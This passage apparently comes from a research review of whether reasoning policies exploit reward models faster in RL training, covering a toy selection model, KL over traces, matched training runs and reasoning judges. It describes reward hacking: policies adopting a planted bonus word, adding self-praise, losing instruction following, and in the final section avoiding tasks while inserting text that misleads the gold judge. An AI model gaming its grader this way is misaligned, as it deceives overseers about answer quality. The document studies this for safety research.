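While it is thinking, a policy can't send drafts to the reward model and see their scores, which would be very useful for finding the reward model's errors. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model repeatedly propose and refine hypotheses about what a reward model wrongly favours. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, favours redundant spacing, which a policy would be unlikely to guess. Feedback can also produce exploitation without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), GPT-3.5 repeatedly revised essays in response to a language-model judge. The judge's ratings rose while human experts' ratings of quality stalled or fell. The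 effect was weaker with GPT-4.

The policy does get feedback between traces, though. Training adjusts its parameters according to the scores, and what it learns can affect its internal estimate. Jiang and colleagues showed this on a small scale by training 50 copies of Qwen3-8B to pick an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists. The internal reading was highest for that word in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. Since a high reading goes with less backtracking, a policy might also become less likely to revise a draft that contains a rewarded quirk. Jiang and colleagues did not test that directly, but models that had to use their preferred word in a coding task wrote fewer explanatory comments, which also happens when the reading is raised artificially.

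Reflection might also let a policy fix a bad answer before submitting it, for example by rereading a draft and removing an invented fact. The findings in *First Try Matters* count against this argument too, because they suggest that such corrections are rare. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a model's first reasoning step is wrong, its final answer is usually wrong too. And if a flawed reward model gives higher scores to answers containing the invented fact, training makes the policy less likely to remove it.

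Thinking could slow exploitation by improving answers, since a policy can then score well without exploiting the reward model's errors. Bhaskar and colleagues' thinking policies scored 1.5 to 4 points higher than the matched non-thinking ones, on average across their benchmarks. But training can still reinforce errors when answers are good, because it works on differences in score between answers. Once all of a policy's answers to a prompt are about equally good, the remaining differences come mostly from the reward model's errors, and training reinforces them. Better thinking may therefore delay exploitation on hard prompts and make it start sooner on easy ones, where quality has less room to rise.

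### A simple model of internal selection

A toy model, which is not a published result, illustrates how these arguments fit together. For each prompt, a policy independently drafts $k$ answers. Each draft has a quality $q$ and receives a proxy reward of $q+e$, where $e$ is the reward model's error. The policy observes neither the quality nor the proxy reward, so it scores each draft with its own internal estimate $s$ and submits the one with the highest $s$. The variables $q$, $e$ and $s$ are jointly normal with mean 0, and $s$ is scaled to have standard deviation 1.

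Under these assumptions, a draft with estimate $s$ has an expected error of $\mathrm{Cov}(s,e)\,s$ and an expected quality of $\mathrm{Cov}(s,q)\,s$. If $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws, the submitted draft therefore has

$$\mathbb{E}[q]=\mathrm{Cov}(s,q)\,m_k,\qquad \mathbb{E}[e]=\mathrm{Cov}(s,e)\,m_k.$$

The second quantity is the growth in the proxy-gold gap. $m_k$ is about 1.03 for 4 drafts, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64, so each fourfold increase in the number of drafts adds less than the one before.

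Thinking speeds up exploitation only to the extent that the internal estimate tracks the reward model's errors. For example, with 16 drafts and $\mathrm{Cov}(s,q)=0.5$, drafting raises quality by 0.88. If $\mathrm{Cov}(s,e)=0$, proxy reward also rises by 0.88 and the gap doesn't grow. If $\mathrm{Cov}(s,e)=0.3$, proxy reward rises by 1.41 and the gap grows by 0.53.

A thinking policy's gap can grow and still be no larger than a non-thinking policy's at equal proxy reward. If $q$ and $e$ are independent with equal variances, half of each point gained by best-of-n comes from error. A non-thinking policy that gained 1.41 points this way would have a gap of 0.71, compared with 0.53 for the policy that drafted. Drafting widens the gap at equal proxy reward only if the internal estimate gives error more weight relative to quality than the reward model's score does.

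The least realistic assumption is that the drafts are independent. Drafts in one trace usually resemble each other because the policy writes each one with the earlier ones in context. If the drafts have a correlation of 0.75 in every respect, all the gains halve, and the gap in the second case grows by only 0.26.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a related result for selection by a panel of judges. If the panel's average score picks the best of $K$ answers, it overstates the quality of the winner by at most

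$$\bar b+\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

on average, where $\bar b$ is the panel's average bias on the prompt and $v$ bounds the spread of the error in its average score. Errors on which the judges disagree tend to cancel out, while errors they share remain for selection to exploit. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, which takes some outside measure of quality. Reflection faces the same obstacle. If a policy's own estimate contains the reward model's error, comparing more drafts by that estimate will not expose it.

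Policies and reward models probably share some errors from the start. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes if they are more accurate, come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also links greater capability to more similar errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that errors in probe readings of models' activations are at least as correlated as errors in the models' outputs, so the overlap isn't just in wording. These studies mostly concern factual or multiple-choice judgments, and the results may differ for preferences. But Bhaskar and colleagues trained some of their policies from Llama-3.1-8B against a reward model built on the same base, and such a pair is likely to share errors.

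Training can then raise $\mathrm{Cov}(s,e)$ further, as the experiment with arbitrary words suggests. But the estimate may have to change as the policy changes. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) finds estimates of success in a small number of hidden units, and cautions that probes of such units may need updating when the policy changes substantially.

### When the internal estimate copies the proxy

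At the extreme, training could make $s$ a perfect copy of the proxy reward. If the policy then submits the best of 16 drafts each time, and a developer picks the best of 16 submitted answers, the winner has the highest proxy reward of 256 drafts, although the developer believes it is the best of 16.

By the usual formula, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, this raises the KL divergence of the answers from 1.84 to 4.55 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is actually an upper bound. For example, a policy with only one possible answer has a KL of zero at any $n$. The bound should be close for long answers, because each one is improbable.

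This could raise gold reward at first and then lower it, as in the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, $R=d(\alpha-\beta d)$ with $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. With the hypothetical values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$, gold reward peaks at 0.83, near $n=43$.

| Developer's selection | Gold reward without drafting | Gold reward with 16 internal drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.61 | 0.83 (acts like best of 64) |
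| Best of 16 | 0.80 | 0.77 (acts like best of 256) |

With best-of-16, thinking pushes the policy past the peak in gold reward, which falls slightly. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, the winner's proxy reward rises from 1.77 to about 2.83 standard deviations above average, so the gap between proxy and gold reward grows by much more than gold reward falls. With best-of-4, the same thinking raises gold reward substantially. In this extreme case, thinking moves the policy further along the same curve, and whether that helps depends on how much selection the developer adds. A developer who chose $n$ by testing a non-thinking policy would set it too high for the thinking one.

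### KL over traces and answers

A KL penalty on a thinking policy normally covers every token, in the trace as well as in the answer. With $\pi_0$ as the starting policy and $\pi$ as the trained one, the chain rule splits the divergence over trace $z$ and answer $y$ for a given prompt into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z,y)\,\|\,\pi_0(z,y)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y)\,\|\,\pi_0(y)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z\mid y)\,\|\,\pi_0(z\mid y)\big)\Big].$$

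The last term is never negative, so the total is at least as large as the divergence over answers alone.

Suppose the starting policy submits one of its 16 drafts at random, and the trained policy draws its drafts from the same distribution but always submits the one with the highest proxy reward. Only the choice has changed, so the total divergence is $\log 16$, or 2.77 nats. The divergence over submitted answers is 1.84 nats. The remaining 0.94 nats come from the rest of the trace, because the other 15 drafts now always score lower than the submitted one.

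A limit on the total divergence therefore also limits how far the answers can move, and in that sense the penalty still protects against exploitation. But in a long trace, changes in wording can use up much of that limit without changing the answers. If the wording of a 2,000-token trace drifts by an average of 0.002 nats per token, the total reaches 4 nats, nearly as much as best-of-256. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) also points out that the divergence estimated from a single sample is a sum over tokens, so its variance grows with the length of the trace.

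Developers who want a policy to learn new ways of reasoning therefore have a reason to weaken or drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a reinforcement learning system for long reasoning, omits it because long-reasoning models can move far from their starting point anyway. That system checks the final answer with a program. If a learned reward model scores the answers instead, dropping the penalty also removes a restraint on them.

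Even when the penalty is kept, it may restrain the wrong part of the trace. Zhao and colleagues note that a draft can run to hundreds of tokens, each adding to the penalty, while the decision to keep or redo it adds only one small term. The penalty therefore discourages changes to the drafts much more than changes to how the model chooses among them. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) includes a similar lemma for training that rewards agreement with the model's most common answer, where changing the short final answer incurs a smaller penalty than changing the whole line of reasoning. Both arguments rest mainly on the number of tokens changed, but a drastic change to a single token can also incur a large penalty. Even so, choosing the best of 16 drafts in the example above incurs a penalty of at most 2.77 nats, whether each draft is ten words long or a thousand.

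Penalising only the answer tokens doesn't solve the problem, because implementations compare the probabilities that the trained and starting policies assign to each answer token given the same trace. Suppose the policy learns to write "end with an invitation to keep chatting" in its trace, and the starting policy would also follow that instruction if given the trace. The answer tokens then incur no penalty, even though the policy's answers have changed.

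### What each argument predicts

Drafting, reasoning about the grader and variety could each lead a thinking policy to exploit an error sooner, so earlier exploitation alone won't show which is responsible. Experimenters can separate these explanations by scoring the drafts that the policy discards, comparing errors it could guess with arbitrary ones, and recording how common a feature was before training.

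| Argument | What an experiment should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The policy drafts and compares answers | Submitted drafts have higher proxy rewards and larger gaps than discarded ones. Making the policy submit its first draft removes the effect. |
| The policy reasons about the grader | Thinking speeds up the exploitation of guessable errors, such as a liking for confident prose, but not of arbitrary ones. |
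| Varied traces give varied answers | Overrated features are already more common in the thinking policy's answers before training. Making the non-thinking policy's answers equally varied removes the difference. |
| The policy cannot query the reward model while thinking | Thinking gives no advantage on arbitrary errors early in training. Letting the policy see scores between drafts speeds exploitation sharply. |
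| Reflection catches bad answers | Overrated features are more common in discarded drafts than in submitted ones, at least until training weakens the habit. |
| Thinking raises true quality | The thinking policy has a smaller gap at equal proxy reward, especially on prompts where thinking helps most. |

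## Training runs with and without thinking against the same reward model

The most direct way to test whether thinking makes a policy better at exploiting a reward model is to train two copies of the policy against the same reward model and let only one think. Three groups have published such runs. All three wanted better chat models, and only Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for exploitation, in an appendix. They found signs that thinking speeds up exploitation, but from very few runs. Nobody has tracked gold reward for both kinds of policy.

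### Matched Llama and Qwen policies

Bhaskar and colleagues started with four models, the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruct model's developer has also trained it to follow instructions. To teach the models the format, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answer about 6,000 prompts, writing a plan before each answer. They then trained one copy of each model on both the plans and the answers, and another copy on the answers alone.

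Both copies then trained with GRPO on 7,560 real user requests, against an open-weight reward model from the Skywork series. Each of the 120 steps used 64 requests, with eight answers each. The KL penalty was very small ($\beta=0.001$). The table gives average scores on three chat benchmarks (WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2) before and after this training. In all three, a language model compares each answer with a reference model's answer.

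| Starting model | Non-thinking copy | Thinking copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 → 32.1 | 11.5 → 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 → 31.0 | 18.8 → 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 → 35.8 | 19.4 → 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 → 31.8 | 21.1 → 39.2 |

The thinking copies finished 3 to 8 points ahead, but they were already ahead before reinforcement learning started. During training, the lead shrank for the two base models and grew for the two instruct models. So these runs don't show that a thinking policy reliably gains more from training against a reward model, whether by writing better answers or by exploiting the reward model's errors.

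The scores come from AI judges, which may share some of the reward model's errors. As a check, the researchers ranked answers to 50 WildBench prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred the thinking Llama-3.1-8B policy to its non-thinking counterpart 62% of the time. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time. This is mild evidence that the thinking policy's lead is real, but it doesn't show how either policy's quality changed during training.

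### The planted error

In an experiment reported in the appendix, Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the training of the two Llama-3.1-8B copies but added 6.81 points, half a standard deviation of the reward, to the score of any response containing the word "absolutely". They then recorded how often the policies used the word.

| Training step | Non-thinking copy | Thinking copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
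| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The word caught on about 30 steps earlier in the thinking copy, then spread about equally fast in both copies. At step 40, the thinking copy was roughly where the non-thinking copy was at step 70, and at step 70 it was where the non-thinking copy was at step 100.

At step 70, the word added about 6.5 points to the thinking copy's average reward and only 1.3 to the other's. By step 100 the two were level. This early gap could matter a lot to a developer who stops training early.

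The thinking copy's lead is surprising because fewer of its outputs contained the word at the start of training. In a group of eight answers, it had an 8% chance of using the word at least once, compared with 22% for the non-thinking copy. This counts against the idea that thinking helps by making answers more varied, at least for this word. The bonus was also too arbitrary to predict through reasoning.

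Planning may also make it easier for training to change many answers at once. If the policy learns to plan an enthusiastic opening, that one habit could add "absolutely" to answers on every subject. This is speculation, but someone could test it by reading the traces from steps 30 to 50.

The difference could also be due to chance, because the table describes one training run of each kind, with no repeats from other random seeds. Each step produced 512 outputs, enough to tell 15% from 3% easily, so sampling noise within a run is not the problem. But the step at which a rare behaviour becomes common may depend on which outputs happened to contain it and what else those outputs got right or wrong. Nobody knows how much that step would vary between two non-thinking runs. If it varied by 30 steps, the result would not be evidence that thinking had an effect.

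It is also unclear what the percentages count. Bhaskar and colleagues use "response" for the answer without its trace, so the bonus presumably depended on the answer alone. The table, however, counts "rollouts", which can mean the whole output. If it includes traces, the thinking copy had more text in which the word could appear. The low figure at step 0 suggests that traces added little at first, but the policy could have started using the word in its plans later.

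The comparison is also per training step, and a thinking policy writes more tokens in each step. In the main experiment, the thinking Llama-3.1-8B policy averaged about 260 tokens of thinking on the benchmarks. If a typical answer were 600 tokens long, the thinking policy would have produced about 1.4 times as many tokens per step, and would have reached 96% after about as many tokens as the non-thinking policy needed to reach 95%. Counting steps is reasonable for measuring how many updates a policy needs to learn an error, but token counts are more relevant to a developer with a fixed computing budget, and the thinking policy's lead might be small when measured in tokens.

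Finally, the researchers didn't measure how the word affected the answers. An extra "absolutely" harmlessly adds 6.81 points, so the gap between proxy and gold reward grew without the gold reward necessarily falling. The results may differ for errors that policies can exploit only by making answers worse.

### Habits that nobody planted

In the appendix, Bhaskar and colleagues also report on four habits that people often complain about in chat models. They measured these in answers to the 1,829 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, before and after training with the ordinary reward. The table gives the average change per answer.

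| Habit | Non-thinking copy | Thinking copy |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | +166 | +170 |
| Number of bullet points | +6.83 | +3.10 |
| Ends by inviting more conversation (share of answers) | +0.176 | +0.232 |
| Praises itself, as in "a comprehensive response" (share of answers) | +0.114 | +0.217 |

Both copies became wordier by almost exactly the same amount. The non-thinking copy added more than twice as many bullet points as the thinking copy, which added more closing invitations and nearly twice as much self-praise. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that thinking and non-thinking policies exploit different features, and that the thinking policies exploit subtler ones. They suggest elsewhere that planning helps a model avoid common presentation faults such as bullet-point formatting, which would explain why the thinking copy added fewer bullets.

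With this many prompts, sampling noise in how much more one copy changed than the other should be no more than about 2.3 percentage points for the last two rows. The gap in self-praise (10.3 points) is much larger than that, and the gap in closing invitations (5.6 points) is somewhat larger. But there was again only one run of each kind, and two non-thinking runs might also differ on these measures.

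A bigger problem is that a habit that grows during training isn't necessarily an exploit. To call self-praise an exploit, the researchers would have to show that the reward model scores an answer higher for calling itself comprehensive, and that people don't. A simple test would be to delete the self-praise from a few hundred answers and score them again. Similarly, some users may welcome an offer of further help. The researchers also compared the copies at the end of training rather than at equal proxy reward. If the thinking copy had the higher proxy reward by then, the non-thinking copy might have picked up the same habits with another hundred steps.

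### What the reward model could not see

The same paper has a result relevant to exploitation, although the researchers don't discuss it in those terms. They also tested their policies on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with simple constraints such as "do not use commas". Whether an answer meets such a constraint is a matter of fact, so the scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. The table shows scores before and after training with GRPO.

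| Starting model | Non-thinking copy | Thinking copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 → 36.8 | 56.0 → 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.6 → 38.4 | 56.4 → 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.8 → 61.2 | 72.3 → 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.6 → 63.0 | 66.4 → 60.1 |

The thinking copy lost more in all four pairs. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained with PPO instead, it again lost more in all four, and with DPO it lost more in three of the four. These twelve comparisons aren't independent, because they share four pairs of starting models, but a difference that appears in eleven of them is unlikely to come from one unusual run.

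The researchers attribute the general decline in instruction following to the reward model. A reward model trained on preferences is poor at detecting whether an answer followed a specific instruction, so its scores do little to keep the policy following instructions. By their explanation, training trades instruction following, which the reward model measures poorly, for qualities it measures better, and the thinking policies lost more instruction following than the others.

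The thinking copies may have lost more points only because they started higher, which would be less worrying. Before training, they led by 5.4 points on average, perhaps because they used their plans to review the constraints. After training, both groups scored about 50. Training may have replaced plans that checked for commas with plans that earned more reward. IFBench, a harder test of the same kind, showed no consistent difference between the groups. Nobody recorded the reward model's scores on these prompts, so the losses are not a measured proxy-gold gap.

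### Weaker and stronger reward models

If thinking makes a policy better at exploiting reward models, a worse reward model should hurt a thinking policy more than a non-thinking one. Bhaskar and colleagues trained both Llama-3.1-8B copies again with ArmoRM, a reward model they consider weaker than their usual one, and with Skywork-V2, which they consider stronger. With ArmoRM, the thinking copy's results look much like exploitation.

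| Benchmark | Non-thinking copy | Thinking copy |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 26.8 → 30.9 | 29.7 → 43.3 |
| WildBench (chat) | −10.6 → −10.2 | −1.6 → −5.9 |
| Creative writing | 75.2 → 71.2 | 75.1 → 63.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 59.7 → 58.9 | 61.1 → 54.6 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 26.4 → 35.4 | 30.5 → 32.6 |

The thinking copy gained 13.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 4.3 on WildBench, even though both test chat. The WildBench judge uses a checklist for each prompt, which Bhaskar and colleagues say makes the benchmark less open to reward hacking, while the AlpacaEval judge picks an answer without one. A policy that had learned to write more impressive but less useful answers would produce this pattern, which is much weaker in the non-thinking copy. The thinking copy also lost almost 12 points in creative writing, three times the non-thinking copy's loss.

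With Skywork-V2, the stronger reward model, the thinking copy's general knowledge score fell from 61.1 to 47.7, a larger drop than with ArmoRM, while the non-thinking copy's score fell from 59.7 to 55.6. These results don't fully support the researchers' own conclusion that a weak reward model causes losses outside chat, especially with thinking, and that a strong one can avoid them.

The knowledge score can also drop sharply with the usual reward model. In one variant, GPT-4.1-mini rather than Gemini wrote the examples for the initial imitation training. The thinking copy's score then fell from 68.2 to 56.3 during reinforcement learning, while the non-thinking copy's score rose slightly. Knowledge scores in thinking policies seem prone to fall for reasons that have little to do with the reward model's quality. For example, training on chat may have changed how these policies reason about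 multiple-choice questions, which would be a side effect rather than an exploit.

The loss in creative writing is a better candidate for exploitation, because it did not occur with either Skywork model. But across the chat benchmarks, the reward model's quality mattered no more with thinking than without it. Moving from ArmoRM to Skywork-V2 raised the chat average by 24.3 points for the non-thinking copy and 24.2 for the thinking copy.

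### A second set of matched runs

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reused the imitation and reinforcement learning data from Bhaskar and colleagues but trained their own reward models on 40,500 human comparisons. They mainly studied judges that write out their reasoning, but they also trained thinking and non-thinking policies against ordinary reward models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The reward models scored only the final answers. The thinking policies also earned a bonus for using the right format, so their reward was not quite the same as that of the non-thinking policies.

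With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the thinking policy led the non-thinking policy by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 before reinforcement learning. After training, it led by 2.9 points with the smaller reward model and 3.1 with the larger one. Using the larger reward model raised the thinking policy's score by 2.7 points and the non-thinking policy's by 2.5. If the thinking policy had been exploiting the smaller model's errors much more than the non-thinking policy, switching to the better model should have helped it by a wider margin.

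Results on general knowledge were mixed. With the smaller reward model, the thinking Llama policy lost 3.1 points on MMLU-Redux and the non-thinking one lost 0.2. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the thinking policy lost 2.1 points and the non-thinking one lost 3.6.

These runs are poor at detecting overoptimization, though, because of how Wang and colleagues chose which model to test. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one that did best on 500 held-out prompts, using AlpacaEval 2's method of judging. This is good practice for developing a model, but if a thinking policy had peaked early and then got worse, they would have picked the checkpoint near the peak, and the decline would not appear in their results. The runs do show that a developer who validates checkpoints this way can get the benefit of thinking without an obvious penalty.

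### A thinking policy that peaked and fell

*Thinking LLMs* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper, shows something closer to an overoptimization curve. It trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to think before answering, using no example traces. For each prompt, the model wrote eight outputs, each with thoughts followed by an answer, and a judge scored only the answers. The model was then trained with DPO to prefer the best-scoring output, thoughts included, over the worst. Wu, Lan and colleagues repeated this for up to four rounds, with 5,000 new prompts in each, and trained a non-thinking copy the same way.

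The preprint *Thinking LLMs* (2024) reports scores after every round. The table shows the runs judged by the Self-Taught Evaluator, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

| Round | Arena-Hard, non-thinking | Arena-Hard, thinking | AlpacaEval 2, non-thinking | AlpacaEval 2, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.6 | 14.1 | 24.9 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 29.6 | 24.0 | 34.8 | 32.0 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 30.6 | 40.3 | 40.2 |
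| 3 | 33.1 | 27.2 | 43.6 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 33.2 | 24.3 | 42.6 | 46.8 |

On Arena-Hard, the thinking policy peaked in the second round and then lost 6 points, while the non-thinking policy levelled off near 33. On AlpacaEval 2, the same thinking policy kept improving for another round and finished 4 points ahead. The Arena-Hard scores alone therefore aren't enough to conclude that only the thinking policy overoptimised.

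Length may explain the disagreement. AlpacaEval 2 corrects its scores for length, but the Arena-Hard figures are plain win rates, which tend to favour longer answers. Training with the Self-Taught Evaluator needed a strong length penalty to stop answers growing, and a penalty that made answers too short would lower the Arena-Hard score but not the AlpacaEval score. The preprint doesn't give answer lengths for these runs. In another set of runs, the thinking policy's answers averaged about 1,600 characters after one round and the non-thinking policy's about 2,800. Without the judge's own scores for each round, there is no way to tell whether proxy reward was still rising as the Arena-Hard score fell.

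With ArmoRM as the judge, the drop mostly disappeared. On the same prompts, the thinking policy scored 25.7, 31.0, 32.8 and 30.1 on Arena-Hard over the four rounds, and the non-thinking policy scored 27.1, 31.4, 31.1 and 30.4. In the best configuration, with different prompts and more specific instructions on how to think, the thinking policy reached 37.3 in the last round and was still improving.

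Wu and colleagues also saw a decline in a skill that the judges rarely tested. When they asked for only the final number on grade-school maths problems, the non-thinking model's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 51.3% over four rounds, and the thinking model's fell from 57.2% to 21.4%. With the ordinary wording, both stayed near 78%. Only about 2% of the training prompts involved maths, so the judges' scores gave the thinking policy little incentive to keep doing calculations in its trace. This resembles the IFEval result. A reward model shapes the trace through the answers it scores, and abilities that don't affect those answers can fade.

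### Longer answers and longer traces

Writing longer answers is the most common way for a policy to exploit a reward model's stylistic biases, according to Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking. For example, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO against a reward model doubled Qwen3-8B's average response on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward that took length into account, the average barely changed (1,178 tokens) and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the extra length was unnecessary.

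There is some reason to expect thinking policies to rely on length less. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of an answer predicts the implicit reward in models trained with DPO and similar methods. They fitted the line

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\gamma\,|y|+\epsilon,$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $|y|$ is the answer's length and $\epsilon$ is whatever length fails to explain. Length explained much more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion. It also explained more when a strong KL penalty kept a model close to its starting point. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little room to move, falls back on simple features.

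If thinking acts like extra capacity, a thinking policy should rely less on length and more on subtle features. Bhaskar and colleagues' results agree with half of this prediction. Their thinking copy used fewer bullet points and more closing invitations, but it lengthened its answers just as much as the non-thinking copy. The analogy between thinking and capacity is also loose, since Rafailov and colleagues compared models of different sizes, none of which wrote reasoning traces.

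Correcting for length doesn't remove overoptimization, either. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the training of their 2.8-billion-parameter model, it still overoptimised, and possibly more than before. Wu and colleagues used a simpler correction. Among the eight answers to a prompt, they standardised both the judge's scores $s$ and the lengths $l$ to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and replaced each score with

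$$N(s)-\rho\,N(l).$$

Here $N$ denotes standardisation and $\rho$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty kept answers from getting longer, but the thinking policy's Arena-Hard score still fell.

Much of the apparent improvement from reward models survives a correction for length. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on chat prompts with a reward model and another on maths problems with a programmed check. The reward-model copy won 79.4% of its Arena-Hard comparisons and the other won 64.2%. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered these figures to 77.0% and 62.8%, so the lead shrank from 15.2 points to 14.2. They didn't compare thinking with non-thinking policies.

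For thinking policies, the difference between a longer answer and a longer trace matters. A reward model that scores only the answer can't reward a long trace, so a growing trace isn't length gaming in the usual sense. Traces also grow in training that uses no reward model. *Ring-Zero* (2026), on training a trillion-parameter model to reason, describes a "length inertia" in which outputs keep getting longer even on easy questions. Doubling the maximum length nearly doubled the average output length, with little gain in reward.

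Traces can also get shorter during training against a reward model. When Wu and colleagues trained models against ArmoRM, the average trace fell from 815 characters to 314 over four rounds with general instructions to think, and from 2,125 to 1,494 with instructions to draft an answer and evaluate it. The models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2 roughly tripled over those rounds. In contrast, when Bhaskar and colleagues trained base Llama-3.1-8B without first training it to imitate examples, its traces and answers both got longer.

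Many papers report only the combined length of the thinking trace and the answer, which hides how each one changed. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained two recent thinking models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash, against Skywork-V2 for 1,000 steps. The average combined length grew by about 10%, which could mean slightly longer thinking, or much longer answers with shorter thinking.

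On benchmarks scored by an AI judge, GLM-4.7-Flash rose from 28.3 to 60.2 on difficult chat prompts and from 47.5 to 80.6 in creative writing. On IFBench, which tests compliance with precise instructions, it fell from 53.0 to 40.1. Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern, though its IFBench score fell less, from 29.2 to 26.9. A method that cut output by about a third kept nearly all of the gains on the AI-judged benchmarks but didn't restore the IFBench scores, so excess length can't be the main cause of the loss. Current thinking models can clearly get worse at following precise instructions while scoring higher with a reward model, but without a non-thinking copy for comparison, these results can't show how much thinking contributed.

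One remedy is to treat reasoning length and answer length separately in training. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes two penalties for open-ended tasks. One discourages longer responses unless the reasoning also gets longer, and the other penalizes answers above a set length. Experiments on exploitation could at least report both lengths.

### The missing experiment

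None of these studies plots gold reward against proxy reward for both a thinking and a non-thinking policy. Gao and colleagues plotted these curves for policies that answered directly, and Bhaskar and colleagues trained matched pairs but recorded no gold reward. Combining the two designs would not be especially difficult, since a run of 120 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model is small by current standards.

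Researchers could use Gao and colleagues' set-up, in which a large reward model is the gold standard and smaller models of several sizes are the proxies. They would train thinking and non-thinking copies of one model against each proxy, removing the reasoning traces before scoring. They would save checkpoints often and keep training well after gold reward had peaked. About five random seeds for each kind of policy would show whether a difference like the 30-step lead on "absolutely" is larger than the variation between runs.

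If both policies followed the same curve of gold reward against proxy reward, and the thinking policy only moved along it faster, thinking would speed up exploitation without making it more severe at a given proxy reward. A developer could then respond by stopping training earlier. Stopping earlier would help less if the thinking policy had lower gold reward at the same proxy reward. The thinking policy could also have higher gold reward at the same proxy reward, if better reasoning let it earn more of its proxy reward through better answers instead of exploitation.

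Planting errors in the reward model would make the results easier to interpret. One error could be arbitrary, like the bonus for "absolutely", and another guessable, such as a bonus for sounding certain. A third could reward something that makes the answer worse, such as leaving out a caveat the question calls for. Before training, the researchers should match how often the two copies show each behaviour. They should apply the bonuses only to the answer, not to the reasoning trace.

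The gold model would also need checking, since it could share the proxies' weaknesses, especially if it came from the same family. Human ratings at a few checkpoints, matched for proxy reward, would help catch this. Fifty prompts would be too few, because reliably detecting a true preference of 55% to 45% takes around 800 comparisons.

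## Reward models that reason, and other stronger graders

A developer whose policy exploits a reward model can try to build a better reward model. Reasoning judges are an obvious candidate, because they usually match preference labels more closely than judges that score without reasoning. So far they have not made exploitation impossible, so whether the policy thinks could still matter. In the most detailed experiment, a policy that doesn't think learned to mislead even the gold judge.

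### Training against judges that reason

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, kept Gao and colleagues' design of a gold standard and weaker proxies, but used language models that grade answers from 0 to 9 for both. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b at its high effort setting. The researchers used its scores on about 164,000 answers to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 series, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

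The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. The policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, all of which answer without reasoning first. They trained for up to 1,200 steps, and both the training judge and the gold judge scored checkpoints on 1,000 new prompts.

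Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely exploiting it. Most reached the top score of 9 from their training judge, while the gold judge's scores rose, peaked and fell. Larger judges generally led to a higher peak and a later fall, but the scores still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. None of the four KL penalty strengths tested with that judge prevented the exploitation.

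Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters again came close to the top score from the training judge, but this time their gold scores kept rising too. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, gold scores still fell, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

The gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. To find out why, Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. The policy consistently avoided the task and added text that misled the judge about whether the answer was acceptable. The gold judge gave such answers high marks even though it was instructed to look for answers crafted to win a high score, and more specific warnings didn't help.

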